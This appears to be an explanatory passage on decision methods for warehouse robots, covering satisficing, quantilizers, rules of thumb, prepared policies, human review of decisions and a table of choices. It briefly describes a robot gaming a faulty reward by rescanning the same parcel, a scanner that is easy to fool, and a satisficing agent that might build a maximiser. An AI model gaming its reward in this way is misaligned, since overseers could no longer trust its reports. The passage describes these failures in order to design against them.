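The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The chooser sets a threshold, examines options in turn and takes the first one that meets it. Suppose the values of possible routes are spread evenly between 0 and 10 points. A robot that accepts the first route worth at least 8 examines five routes and earns 9 points on average. Raising the threshold to 9.9 adds less than a point on average, but the robot must examine an average of 100 routes. If no route can meet the threshold, the search never ends, so the robot also needs a deadline or a threshold that falls over time.

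Satisficing saves computation, but it doesn't make a faulty reward safe. The first plan to reach the threshold may be the one that scans the same parcel repeatedly. MIRI also objects that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser, because this is an effective way to reach its threshold. A quantilizer is less likely to build one, provided its accepted policy would hardly ever do so.

Rules of thumb need even less computation. The rule "recharge below 30%" prevents most flat batteries without any planning. But the rule "take the nearest parcel" always passes over a much more valuable one farther away, as would a planner with a short lookahead. A rule of thumb works only while the conditions it depends on hold, so somebody has to check it again when the floor plan or the workload changes.

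The team can also do the planning in advance. A slow planner runs overnight in the environment model, and a network learns to copy its choices so that it can choose actions immediately during the day. In one experiment, Ross and colleagues trained a policy to copy a near-optimal planner for the video game Super Mario Bros. A prepared policy can fail in situations that the planning didn't cover, so it needs a safe default action. Stopping is safe in an empty aisle but not in front of a moving forklift.

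### Leaving the decision to people

People should make a decision themselves, rather than leave it to an algorithm, when a mistake would be serious and irreversible and there are too few past cases to test a policy. After an accident, for example, a supervisor should decide whether robots may re-enter the aisle. People should also decide when they disagree about what a good outcome is. An algorithm can calculate how much a lower speed limit would reduce deliveries, but people have to decide how much inconvenience the drivers should accept.

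Asking a person to decide works only if the decision can wait and the person has the time and information to make it well. Ten robots make about 200 deliveries an hour. If they ask for help with 2% of these, an operator has four decisions an hour. At 20%, the operator has one every 90 seconds and will probably start approving requests without checking them. The operator also needs evidence from outside the planner, such as a live camera view, because a plan based on a faulty prediction will look safe on the planner's display.

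### A decision table for the warehouse

| Decision | What is missing | Choice | What it needs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving considerately around people | A written reward | Copy skilled drivers and ask them to correct the robot | An expert throughout training | Mistakes that nobody can undo |
| Weighing late parcels against storage space | The weights in the reward | Infer them from planners' past decisions | A full list of aims and good past decisions | An aim that nobody listed |
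| Stacking parcels neatly | A written reward | Learn from comparisons | Reviewers who can see what matters | Damage that the camera hides |
| Delivering parcels when the scanner is easy to fool | A trustworthy reward | Combine the scanner's reward with demonstrations | Mostly honest demonstrations | A discriminator that relies on superficial details |
| Choosing faster routes by a rough score | A trustworthy reward | Sample from the best tenth of accepted routes | An accepted policy that rarely does harm | Harm that adds up over many trips |
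| Choosing a gripper setting | A trusted environment model | Bandit method | Quick results and cheap mistakes | Delayed effects |
| Replacing the driving policy | A trusted environment model | Controlled trial by shift | Many shifts and affordable mistakes | A trial that ends before drivers adapt |
| Setting a speed for an unfamiliar floor | Probabilities of the conditions | Minimax regret | A short list of realistic conditions | Too much caution |
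| Rerouting within a second | Computation | Take the first route that is good enough, or use a prepared policy | A sensible threshold and a safe default | A situation that nobody prepared for |
| Re-entering an aisle after an accident | An agreed reward and enough past cases | Leave it to a supervisor | Time and independent evidence | Approval out of habit |
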